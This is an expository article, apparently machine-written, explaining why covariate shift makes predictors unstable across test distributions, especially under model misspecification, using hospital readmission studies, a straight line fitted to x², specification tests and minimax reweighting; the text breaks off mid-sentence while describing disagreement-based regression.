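# Why covariate shift makes predictors unstable across test distributions, especially when the model is misspecified

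## Covariate shift, misspecification and instability

Covariate shift occurs when inputs, which statisticians call covariates, have different frequencies in the data used to build a predictor and in the cases people later apply it to. The relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The term comes from a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer five years ahead from recent smoking habits. If a public smoking ban changes the population's habits, heavy smokers may become rarer, but someone who smokes as much as before runs the same risk.

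The harm from such a change depends largely on the model. If the model is too simple to express the true relation, training fits it to the region where the training inputs lie, and its error can differ widely between populations, even with unlimited training data.

Hospitals encounter covariate shift when they use a risk score built at another hospital. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, built models of 30-day readmission at four hospitals in the Boston area and applied each hospital's model to the other three. The models used age, sex, race, diagnoses and length of stay. The average age at discharge was 35 at McLean Hospital and 46 at Massachusetts General. Black patients accounted for 5% of stays at McLean and 23% at Brigham and Women's. The researchers measured performance with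 the F1 score, which combines the share of readmissions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The average F1 score was 0.661 when models were tested at the hospital where they were built and 0.616 when they were tested at the others.

That drop has several possible causes, which can't be distinguished from the two averages alone. Patients at other hospitals may be harder for any model to predict. The models may be too simple and fitted to a mix of patients that differs from the test hospital's. Each training set held only 1,053 stays, so some of the loss may be sampling error. The same patient may also face a different risk at a different hospital. Massachusetts General was an exception to the drop. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained at McLean did nearly as well there as one trained on Massachusetts General's own patients. Ren and colleagues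 attribute this to records that are "inherently easier to predict".

### The setting in symbols

Let X be a patient's inputs and Y the outcome. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how common each kind of patient is. P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with the same inputs. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and test while P(Y|X) stays the same.

Write $p(x)$ for the density of inputs in the training distribution $P$ and $q(x)$ for their density in the test distribution $Q$. The density ratio

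$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

is how much more likely an input is in the test distribution than in training. If complex cases make up 20% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another, their density ratio is 4. The largest value of the ratio, C, serves Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, as the measure of how severe a shift is. It equals 1 when the two input distributions agree and exceeds 1 otherwise. Multiplying by $w(x)$ turns an average over training cases into an average over test cases, which is the idea behind importance weighting, a common remedy.

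Some theoretical work assumes less than an unchanged P(Y|X). Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, require only that the average outcome at each input, $f^*(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, stay the same. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, the two assumptions are equivalent, because the average is the probability of readmission, which determines the whole distribution. For an outcome such as cost or blood pressure, the scatter around the average can change even if the average does not.

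A model class $\mathcal F$ is the set of predictors from which training picks one. The class is well specified if it contains $f^*$ and misspecified otherwise. The logistic regression that Ren and colleagues used adds up one effect per input. If the effect of a long stay is larger for older patients than for younger ones, no choice of coefficients can represent that, so the class is misspecified.

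A test environment is one particular test distribution. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, count subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as environments; a hospital or a state is another natural case. The raw error of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is here its mean squared error,

$$R_e(f) = E_e\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

Instability is the variation of $R_e(f)$ across environments for a fixed $f$. We can measure it by the variance of $R_e(f)$ or by the gap between the best and worst environments.

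### Three parts of the error

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, chooses the model in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest average error on the training data. Call the result $\hat f$, and let $f_P$ be the model that the same procedure would reach with unlimited data from $P$. The error of $\hat f$ on a test distribution then has three parts:

$$R_Q(\hat f) = \underbrace{E_Q[\sigma^2(X)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E_Q[(f^* - f_P)^2]}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{E_Q[(f^* - \hat f)^2] - E_Q[(f^* - f_P)^2]}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

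Here $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the outcome among cases with input $x$. All three parts are averages over the test inputs, so a change of inputs alone can move any of them. (With a misspecified model the last part can even be negative, when a small sample happens to push $\hat f$ in a direction that suits $Q$.)

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each treat two types of patient, routine and complex. At both hospitals, 10% of routine patients and 50% of complex patients return within a month. Hospital A's patients are 80% routine and 20% complex, and Hospital B's are the reverse.

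The noise in a yes-or-no outcome with true probability $r$ has variance $r(1-r)$, so a routine patient contributes 0.09 and a complex one 0.25. A perfect predictor, which gives every patient exactly the right probability, has a squared error of 0.122 at A and 0.218 at B. This increase of almost 80% comes entirely from noise.

Under covariate shift, a correct model's predictions stay right for every patient, but its raw error can change. People often say that the shift leaves a correct model unaffected, and Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write in their preface that it "is not an issue" when the conditional model is true, but this applies only to the predictions. The change in raw error is easy to miss because theoretical work often assumes the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ at every input, which keeps the noise term constant. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) do so in *Handling covariate shift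 by model averaging*, for instance. Yes-or-no outcomes almost never satisfy that assumption.

Other performance measures behave the same way. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a risk score and tracked its c-statistic, the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not. They kept the predictor's effect fixed and only made the new patients more alike, by cutting the predictor's standard deviation from 1 to 0.75. The median c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88. A model refitted on the new patients also reached 0.88, so a better model could not have recovered the loss.

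Approximation error arises only when the model is misspecified. Suppose each model in the class assigns a single readmission probability to all patients. Training at Hospital A gives A's overall readmission rate, 18%, which is 8 percentage points too high for routine patients and 32 too low for complex ones. The larger error is rare at A, where the approximation error is 0.0256, but usual at B, where it is 0.0832. Training on more data from A would still give 18%, and testing on more patients from A would not reveal the problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) makes the general point that a good average on held-out data can hide a failure in use if the model's errors are larger for the kinds of input that become more common.

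Estimation error comes from having too few examples. A class with a separate rate for each type of patient is well specified, but if it is trained on 1,000 patients from A, only 200 of them are complex. Its estimate for complex patients is therefore less precise, and B has mostly complex patients. The expected estimation error is about 0.0003 at A and 0.0010 at B. Ten times the data would cut both figures to a tenth. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives the corresponding result for a correct linear model, whose error on the test distribution is the irreducible noise plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. In the worst case, according to Amortila and colleagues, the shift divides the effective sample size by C. More data can make up for this loss, even when it is large, but cannot reduce the single rate's error of 0.0832.

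### Regret

Raw error mixes the difficulty of the cases with the fault of the predictor. Regret takes the difficulty out by comparing the predictor with the best that its own class could do on the same test distribution:

$$\text{Regret}_Q(f) = R_Q(f) - \inf_{g \in \mathcal F} R_Q(g)$$

Both terms contain the same noise, so it cancels. If the class is well specified, its best member is $f^*$, and Freni and colleagues show that for squared error the regret is then the average squared distance between the predictor and $f^*$. A well-specified model with enough data therefore has near-zero regret in every environment that its training inputs cover, even if its raw error varies between environments. Only in this sense is a correct model unaffected by covariate shift.

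For the single rate of 18%, the accounts look like this:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (the error of a perfect predictor) | 0.1220 | 0.2180 |
| Approximation error | 0.0256 | 0.0832 |
| Raw error | 0.1476 | 0.3012 |
| Lowest raw error of any single rate | 0.1476 | 0.2436 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.0576 |

The raw error roughly doubles, rising by 0.1536. Of that increase, 0.0960 comes from noise that would have affected any predictor. The other 0.0576 is regret, the extra error from using A's rate instead of B's own rate, 42%, which would have been the best single prediction for B.

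Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show how raw error can mislead someone choosing between predictors. Suppose one test distribution always produces 0.1, the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1, and the choice is between constant guesses of 0.3 and 0.6. The guess of 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means, but its worst squared error is 0.29, on the coin, compared with 0.26 for the guess of 0.6. The guess of 0.6 therefore wins on worst raw error, but only because the coin is noisy. If regret is a guess's error minus the error of the better guess on the same distribution, 0.3 has the lower worst regret, at 0.03 compared with 0.21.

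However, regret subtracts the error that the class cannot avoid on the test distribution as well as the noise, so a predictor from a poor class can have low regret and still be inaccurate. At Hospital B, regret leaves out the 0.0256 by which the best single rate is worse than a perfect predictor. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case in which worst regret is lower for a predictor with errors of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions than for one with errors of just above 0.5 and 0.4, though few people would prefer the first. Regret is useful for working out where an error came from, but judging whether a score is accurate enough to use on patients requires the raw error.

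### Overlap

Everything so far assumes the overlap condition, which says that any input that can occur in the test distribution could also have occurred in training ($p(x) > 0$ wherever $q(x) > 0$). Theorists usually want a stronger form, in which the density ratio never exceeds some finite $C$. Ulichney and Coston assume this to estimate a model's error at a new site before anyone uses the model there. The Boston readmission records cover patients aged 18 to 65, so the density ratio is infinite for a patient of 80, and no weighting of the records can produce evidence about such a patient. Feng and Tian call that situation "not fixable in general".

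A chapter by Shai Ben-David in the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives an extreme example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label, 1 or 0, depends on the 100th decimal digit. Training inputs come only from the numbers with label 1, and test inputs only from those with label 0. This is covariate shift, because the labelling rule is the same in training and test. The two sets of numbers interleave so finely that no cut-off point separates them. A predictor that always outputs 1 has zero training error but is wrong on every test input. Adding the true rule to the model class would not help, because the true rule and the constant predictor fit the training data equally well.

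A predictor relies on the form of its model to extrapolate to inputs that the training data don't cover. If the true relation is a straight line and the model class contains only straight lines, data from one part of the line determine the rest. But accuracy outside the training range then depends entirely on the assumption that the line stays straight, which cannot be tested with the training data.

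### When the rule itself changes

Covariate shift excludes Y|X shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a third hospital has the same mix of patients as A, but a follow-up clinic has reduced the readmission risk of its complex patients from 50% to 30%. The predictor that was perfect at A is now wrong about the complex patients, who make up a fifth of the total, and its regret against a well-specified class rises from zero to 0.008. Its raw error stays at 0.122, because a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the patient is readmitted. A steady raw error therefore doesn't show that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. In another of the simulations by Nieboer and colleagues, the predictor's effect weakened while the patients became more varied, and the c-statistic stayed at 0.92. It should have risen to 0.96 if the original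 coefficients had still been right.

In medicine, Y|X shift can arise from different standards of care or from unrecorded prognostic factors, such as genomic alterations, according to *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026). It can also arise from differences in how data are extracted. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examines a readmission model transferred from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, and finds that the two hospitals had extracted the feature recording patients' encounters differently. The same value could therefore mean different things about patients at the two hospitals.

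The two kinds of shift are hard to tell apart in real data. In the logistic regressions of Ren and colleagues, each extra day in hospital was associated with about 2% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General and about 1% higher odds at Brigham and Women's and at Faulkner Hospital. This reversal may mean that P(Y|X) differs between the hospitals. But the coefficients of a misspecified model also depend on the mix of patients it was fitted to, so the sign can reverse even when P(Y|X) is the same. And if the new hospital has no recorded outcomes yet, as Ulichney and Coston note, there is no direct way to test whether P(Y|X) is the same there.

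## Theory: the best wrong model depends on where the inputs lie

The coefficients of a misspecified model depend on its training inputs because of what least squares minimises. With unlimited data from the training distribution $P$, it picks the member $g$ of the class with the lowest expected squared error. The noise part of that error is the same for every $g$, so only the distance from the true average outcome $f^*$ affects the choice. The chosen model is

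$$f_P = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal F} \int \big(f^*(x)-g(x)\big)^2\, p(x)\, dx.$$

Least squares therefore finds the model closest to the truth on average over the training inputs. The density $p(x)$ weights the errors, so an error counts more where training inputs are common than where they are rare.

If the class contains $f^*$, then $f^*$ makes the integral zero for every input distribution $p$, so the same model is best for all of them. If the class doesn't contain $f^*$, a closer fit in one region usually means a worse fit in another, and the best model depends on how much weight $p$ gives each region. This is why the best single readmission rate was 18% at Hospital A and 42% at Hospital B. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) likewise notes that the training and test minimisers coincide when the model is correct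 but may differ when it is misspecified.

For a straight line $a + bx$, setting the derivatives to zero gives the normal equations:

$$E_P\big[f^*(X) - a - bX\big] = 0, \qquad E_P\big[X\,(f^*(X) - a - bX)\big] = 0$$

The line's errors are guaranteed to average to zero and be uncorrelated with the input only under $P$. Under another input distribution, they can all have the same sign.

### A line fitted to a curve

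Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ without noise, the class contains all straight lines, and the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The slope of the best line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The average of $x^2$ is 1/3 and the average of $x$ is 1/2, so the intercept is −1/6 and the fit is

$$y = x - \tfrac16, \qquad \int_0^1 \big(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\big)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{180} \approx 0.0056.$$

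The line crosses the curve near 0.21 and 0.79. It runs above the curve between those points and below it outside them, and at $x = 1$ it predicts 0.83 instead of 1. Now test it on inputs from windows of width 0.1:

| Test inputs | Mean squared error of $y = x - 1/6$ | Best line for that window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0064 | $1.1x - 0.302$ |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.0037 | $1.3x - 0.422$ |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.0006 | $1.5x - 0.562$ |
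| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.0020 | $1.7x - 0.722$ |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.0151 | $1.9x - 0.902$ |

The error is 25 times larger in the worst window than in the best, even though there is no noise, training data is unlimited, and the rule is the same in every window. A straight line can fit each window equally well, with an error of about 0.0000006 when refitted to that window, so almost all of the error in the table is regret.

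Noise makes the same instability harder to see. If the outcomes had a noise variance of 0.01 everywhere, the errors would range from 0.0106 to 0.0251, a ratio of only 2.4, but the gap between the two windows would still be 0.0145.

For uniform inputs on any interval, the slope of the best line is twice the midpoint. Training inputs between −1 and 0 would give a slope of −1, and inputs between −1 and 1 would give a slope of 0, as if $x$ had no effect. The coefficient for length of stay in the Boston hospitals could have changed sign in this way.

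A model that fits the training data well can still predict badly elsewhere, because a short enough stretch of a smooth curve looks straight. A line fitted only to data from 0.9 to 1.0 typically misses by less than 0.001 there, so someone with only that data would have little reason to doubt it. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the same line has a mean squared error of about 0.026, which is a typical miss of about 0.16.

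The inputs also affect the fitted line when all samples come from a single distribution. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, point out that when the truth is curved, two random samples give different lines even without noise, because their inputs fall in slightly different places. Textbook standard errors omit this variation because they treat the inputs as fixed and the model as correct. In a regression about homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the textbook standard error for the percentage of industrial buildings was 0.32. The "sandwich" estimator, which doesn't assume a correct model, gave 0.59, and the coefficient's t-value fell from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich standard error was smaller than the textbook one, 0.11 instead of 0.19. Unequal noise can also produce such discrepancies, so they don't prove that the relation is curved.

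### With a correct model, more data removes the loss

When the class is correct, regret comes only from estimation error. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how large it is under covariate shift. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training outcomes most probable. (With normal noise of constant variance, this is least squares.) The method sees $n$ labelled training examples and nothing from the test distribution. Once $n$ is large enough, its regret is, with high probability and up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, at most

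$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\, \mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

$S$ is the source (training) distribution and $T$ is the target (test) distribution. $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Its inverse on the training distribution, $\mathcal I_S^{-1}$, divided by $n$, is roughly the variance of the estimated parameters. $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much a given parameter error raises the expected loss on the test inputs. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it adds up the increase in loss over all parameters.

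With one feature the formula reduces to a ratio. Let $Y = \beta X + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The Fisher information is then just the average of $X^2$. The estimated slope has a variance of about $1/(n\,E_P[X^2])$, and a slope error of $\hat\beta - \beta$ causes a miss of $(\hat\beta-\beta)x$ at input $x$. Squaring the miss and averaging over test inputs gives

$$\text{expected extra squared error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{E_Q[X^2]}{E_P[X^2]}.$$

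If the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test inputs have the same variance but mean 3, the average of $X^2$ is 1 in training and 10 in testing. The shift multiplies the loss by ten, to 0.01 with 1,000 training examples and 0.0001 with 100,000.

In this case the density ratio grows without bound as $x$ increases. The loss still goes to zero as $n$ grows, and Ge and colleagues' theorem holds without a bound on the ratio. For the line fitted to $x^2$, moving all test inputs into the last window gives a density ratio of only 10, but the error there stays at 0.0151 however much training data there is.

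Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any estimation method, even one designed with full knowledge of both input distributions, the expected regret is at least $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T \mathcal I_S^{-1})/(50n)$ for some true parameter values. So when the model class is correct, no method of adapting to the shift can improve on plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant and the logarithmic factor.

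These guarantees hold only when the sample is large enough. In linear regression with $d$ features, the required sample size is of order $d$ for a small change in the average input and of order $d^3$ for a very large one. For logistic regression, the stated requirement grows at least as fast as $d^4$, though Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more than necessary.

The guarantees also require the model class to contain the truth exactly. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to make this approximately true, but their theorem doesn't cover the approximate case. They also show that in some misspecified cases maximum likelihood converges to the wrong model for the test distribution, while maximum likelihood with weighted examples converges to the best model in the class.

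### Testing a model by reweighting its data

Because covariate shift changes the best model only when the model class is wrong, we can test a class by shifting the inputs and checking whether the best model changes. The econometrician Halbert White included a misspecification test in a paper on weighted least squares, *Nonlinear Regression on Cross-Section Data* (White, 1980), and developed the idea in a 1981 article. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) restates the 1981 result. A regression model with independent, identically distributed noise is fitted twice to the same data, once by ordinary least squares and once with a fixed set of non-negative weights on the examples. The weights create an artificial covariate shift, so the test needs no second dataset. If the model is correct, both fits converge to the same parameters, so a difference too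 large for sampling error is evidence of misspecification.

In the $x^2$ example, weighting each training point by $x$ changes the fit from $y = x - 0.167$ to $y = 1.2x - 0.3$. If the true function were a straight line, the weights would not change the fit.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, build on White's test to define a quantity estimated by regression as well specified if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. A slope is well specified when the average outcome is linear in the inputs, even if the noise is uneven or far from normal. The average noise variance is well specified only when the noise has the same variance at every input. A correct model of readmission therefore has well-specified coefficients, but its raw error still depends on the mix of patients.

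Software now makes this check routine. *maars* (2021), a package for the statistical language R, reweights the data along one input at a time and plots how the coefficients change. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) proposes a similar check, still a work in progress, for a survey method that fits a model to respondents and then averages its predictions over the whole population. If the model is right, the estimate should hardly depend on which kinds of people responded.

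White's approach doesn't specify which weights to use, and an analyst who tries many sets until one produces a difference will eventually reject a correct model by chance. Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, avoid this search by using the test inputs, which are often available before any test outcomes, to determine the weights. They estimate the density ratio between the training and test inputs, fit a linear model with and without this ratio as the weights, and combine the differences between the coefficients into a Wald statistic. They reject the model if the statistic is large.

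In simulations, the test detected wrong models on one dataset but mostly missed them on another. In the first dataset, the true relation included the square of an input. Models without the right terms had test errors of about 6 to 138, compared with about 1 for the correct model. With 3,000 cases, the test rejected all five wrong models. In the second dataset, the true relation included two products of inputs. Wrong models had two to five times the error of the correct one, but the test rejected them in only 2 of 65 runs.

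Part of the problem seems to be that the statistic is systematically too small, which would make it miss many wrong models. For a correct model with seven coefficients, it should average about 7, but in Kato and Kawarazaki's 13 runs with such a model, it never exceeded 1.4. One likely reason is that the formula adds the variances of the two fits as if they came from separate samples, although both use the same outcomes.

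On real data, rejection and poor prediction didn't always go together. Kato and Kawarazaki split 5,766 records from a Tennessee class-size experiment into training and test sets in seven different proportions. The test rejected a seven-input model every time, and that model's squared error was about 5, compared with about 0.1 for three smaller models. But when the split was even, the test also strongly rejected the smaller models. Moving coefficients show that the model class is wrong, but its predictions may still be good.

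Passing the test is weaker evidence still. Kato and Kawarazaki acknowledge that a misspecified model can have the same best fit under both distributions, but they regard a model that passes as robust to the shift between training and test data. The $x^2$ example shows that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose about a sixth of the test inputs lie very close to 0, a sixth very close to 1 and the rest very close to 0.5. The best line for these inputs is almost exactly the training line, so the regret is close to zero. But the test error is about 0.014, two and a half times the training error, because the test inputs lie where the line fits worst. The test is sensitive to regret on one test distribution but can miss a large change in raw error.

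Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, directly test whether a candidate function's predictions equal the true average outcome wherever test inputs occur. They estimate the true function flexibly from weighted training data, capping the largest weights to keep the estimate stable. They then use resampling to work out how far the truth could plausibly lie from the estimate, and reject any candidate farther away than that. Because they measure distance over the test inputs, a function can be close to the truth on the training distribution and still fail. The method needs the density ratio, or a good estimate of it.

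### A game over possible test distributions

A specification test can be too strict for someone who only wants to know whether a model will predict well under covariate shift. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with three pictures of straight lines fitted to inputs between −1.5 and 2.5. In the first, the truth is a cubic curve. No line fits the whole range, but a different line fits well between −0.5 and 0.5, so a shift that concentrates the test inputs there matters a great deal. In the second, the truth is a curve that stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best line. The model is wrong, but no test distribution on that range can add more than $\varepsilon^2$ to its squared error. In the third, the truth is a straight line except at a single input, such as one cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. This exception is harmless unless the test population consists largely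 of such patients.

Wen and colleagues replace model correctness with two weaker conditions. A model is a pointwise dominator if, at every input, no other model in the class has a lower expected loss. A correct model meets this condition for standard losses, so it stays the best in its class however the inputs shift. But a pointwise dominator need not be correct, since the only model in a class is trivially a pointwise dominator, however bad it is. Wen and colleagues remark that pointwise dominators almost never exist on real data.

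The weaker condition covers only a chosen set of test distributions. A model is a dominant strategy if it has the lowest expected loss in its class, and therefore zero regret, under every distribution in that set. Every pointwise dominator is a dominant strategy, but not the other way round.

The name comes from a game. A learner chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss small, and an adversary chooses weights on the examples to make it large:

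$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n w_\alpha(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad w_\alpha(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j k_j(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss. Each $k_j$ is either a smooth bump centred on an input or an indicator for a group, such as women or patients over 60. The $\alpha_j$ lie between 0 and a limit $B$, and the weights must average 1. Narrow bumps let the adversary concentrate on small regions, which gives it more test distributions to choose from. When the loss is convex in $\theta$, standard optimisation methods can solve the game.

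Wen and colleagues check for a dominant strategy using the theorem that if one exists, the ordinary, unweighted fit is also dominant. The theorem assumes that equal weights lie in the interior of the adversary's options, so any weighting can be mixed with another in some proportion to give equal weights. The ordinary fit and the dominant strategy tie under equal weights. If the ordinary fit did worse under one of the two weightings, it would have to do better under the other, which is impossible because no model does better than a dominant strategy under any allowed weighting.

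The test compares the worst loss the adversary can inflict on the ordinary fit with the worst loss for the minimax fit, which is the game's solution. If the ordinary fit does worse, no dominant strategy exists, and weighting the data or changing the model class may help. If the two losses are equal, the test is inconclusive because there may still be no dominant strategy, though Wen and colleagues consider such cases contrived.

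Suppose the adversary can divide its weight among the ten windows of width 0.1 in the $x^2$ example. The ordinary line has a worst error of 0.0151. The minimax line, $y = x - 0.145$, lowers the worst error to 0.0103 but raises the average error slightly, from 0.0056 to 0.0060, so no line is best on both measures. The minimax line is still far less accurate in the end windows than a line fitted there, because no line matches $x^2$ across the whole range.

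Wen and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, fitting a linear model to 500 inputs spread evenly between −1.5 and 2. The ordinary and minimax losses were nearly equal for every bump width when the true function was the line $x + 1$, but they differed clearly even with moderately wide bumps when it was the cubic $x^3 - x + 1$.

They then applied it to eight public classification datasets, a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, and records of survival time for 1,523 cancer patients. The cars came from three places of origin, and the researchers trained on cars from the first and tested on each of the others. Wen (2013), in a master's thesis also called *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, gives the exact losses. Five of the eleven comparisons are:

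| Worst-case loss | Linear, ordinary | Linear, minimax | Kernel, ordinary | Kernel, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 1.310 | 1.054 | 1.173 | 1.132 |
| Cars, first to second origin | 0.870 | 0.757 | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Cars, first to third origin | 0.506 | 0.409 | 0.373 | 0.351 |
| German credit | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.609 | 0.610 |
| Cancer survival | 0.883 | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.889 |

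For the linear model, the gap was statistically significant only for liver disorders and the two car comparisons. With a Gaussian kernel model, which is more flexible and can fit curves, no gap was significant. For the cars this looks like a real improvement, since the worst-case loss of the ordinary fit fell by more than a fifth. The evidence is weaker for liver disorders, where the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.17 to 0.51 for the ordinary fit. The gap there may have lost significance mainly because the results became noisier.

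Wen and colleagues also checked whether the test predicted when adaptation would help. Their algorithm, robust covariate shift adjustment, uses the same game but restricts the adversary to weightings that roughly match the averages of certain features in the unlabelled test data. It cut the linear model's test loss from 0.405 to 0.206 on cars from the third origin, from 0.450 to 0.339 on cars from the second, and from 0.788 to 0.721 on the shifted liver data. Three existing weighting methods gave broadly similar gains.

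Weighting changed little where the test had found no significant gap. When the researchers trained on mostly stage-4 cancer patients and tested on mostly earlier stages, weighting lowered the loss from 0.931 to 0.925. When the proportions of men and women differed between training and test data, the loss stayed at about 0.776. On the breast cancer data, all four methods slightly increased the loss. The pattern fits the theory, but the car data can't establish what caused the losses on them, because the relation between a car's features and its fuel consumption may itself differ by origin.

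The outcome of the test depends heavily on how strong an adversary the analyst allows. Wen and colleagues chose a medium bump width because it separated the datasets, whereas the linear models all pass if the adversary is weak enough and all fail if it is strong enough. A strong adversary partly exploits noise, since it can concentrate weight on a few unpredictable cases. Wen notes that this would happen even if the underlying relation were linear. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which shifts are plausible, such as a different balance of ages or disease stages, and a result of "no correction needed" holds only for those shifts.

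## Theory: how far a small approximation error can grow

A misspecified model class can still contain a very good model, like the straight line in Wen and colleagues' second picture, which is always within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. But ordinary training may not find that model, because a model that is almost perfect on common inputs and badly wrong on rare ones can have a lower average training error.

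### Misspecification amplification

Amortila and colleagues worked out how much damage this can do. They assume that some model $\bar f$ in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, and that the density ratio is at most $C$. Within that limit, an adversary may choose the test distribution. They leave out the noise and measure only the squared distance from the truth:

$$D_P(f) = E_P\big[(f-f^*)^2\big], \qquad D_Q(f) = E_Q\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]$$

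With unlimited data, ordinary training picks the model $f_P$ with the lowest $D_P$. Since $\bar f$ is in the class, $D_P(f_P)$ can't exceed $D_P(\bar f)$, which is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The test distribution makes each input at most $C$ times as common as in training, so it can multiply an average of squared errors by at most $C$:

$$D_Q(f_P) \le C\, D_P(f_P) \le C\varepsilon^2$$

With only $n$ training examples, the bound has an extra term of order $C\log|\mathcal F|/n$, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of models in the class. More data shrinks that term toward zero but doesn't reduce $C\varepsilon^2$. Amortila and colleagues call the growth from $\varepsilon^2$ to $C\varepsilon^2$ "misspecification amplification".

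They also prove, using a class of two models, that ordinary training can come arbitrarily close to this bound. The outcome is a fair coin flip at every input, so the true probability is 0.5 everywhere. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and test inputs are uniform between 0 and $1/C$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 25$, all test inputs fall in the lowest 4% of the training range. The good model predicts 0.6 everywhere, an error of 0.1. The bad model predicts 0.99 for the lowest 4% of inputs and the correct 0.5 for all others.

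| Squared distance from the truth | Good model | Bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 4% of inputs (the test set) | 0.0100 | 0.2401 |
| Other 96% of inputs | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Average over training inputs | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |

Ordinary training picks the bad model because its training error is 0.0004 lower, but its test error is 24 times that of the good model. As the bad model's miss rises from 0.49 towards 0.5, where the two models tie in training, its test error approaches $C\varepsilon^2 = 0.25$.

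More training data makes the outcome worse here. The bad model's advantage in training is so small that the coin's noise hides it in a small sample. With 1,000 training examples, ordinary training picks the bad model only about 54% of the time, but with a million it does so more than 99% of the time.

The assumption that $\bar f$ is close to the truth at every input is essential. Suppose the class contains only the bad model. Its root mean squared error over the training inputs is 0.098, so it is within 0.1 of the truth on average. But any method that must return a member of the class will return this model, whose test error is 0.24. Amortila and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot avoid amplification when $\bar f$ is close to the truth only on average. Low average training error is therefore no evidence that a class contains a model that will predict accurately on other distributions.

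### Disagreement-based regression

When the class contains a uniformly good model, a different training method can find one nearly as good. Importance weighting is one option, but it requires knowledge of the test inputs. Amortila and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require this knowledge.

Some existing methods also need no such knowledge, but they have weaknesses. The star algorithm can average two models instead of choosing between them. When the good and bad models tie in training, it returns an equal mix, whose test error is $\tfrac14(\sqrt C+1)^2\varepsilon^2$. This error is 0.09 in the example, which is better than 0.25, but it still grows with $C$. Another method minimises the largest single miss instead of the average squared miss, and it can fail on noisy outcomes even without a shift. If the outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 0.25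 has a largest miss of 0.75, so this method would predict 0.5 instead.

Amortila and colleagues' own method, disagreement-based regression, compares models in pairs and ignores the inputs on which they roughly agree:

1. Set a threshold $\tau$, ideally $3\varepsilon$.
2. For each pair of models $f$ and $g$, keep only the training examples where their predictions differ by at least $\tau$.
3. On those examples, add up the squared errors of $f$ minus those of $g$, and divide by $n$.
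4. Record the largest value of this difference over all choices of $g$. This is the worst comparison for $f$.
5. Return the model whose worst comparison is lowest.

In symbols,

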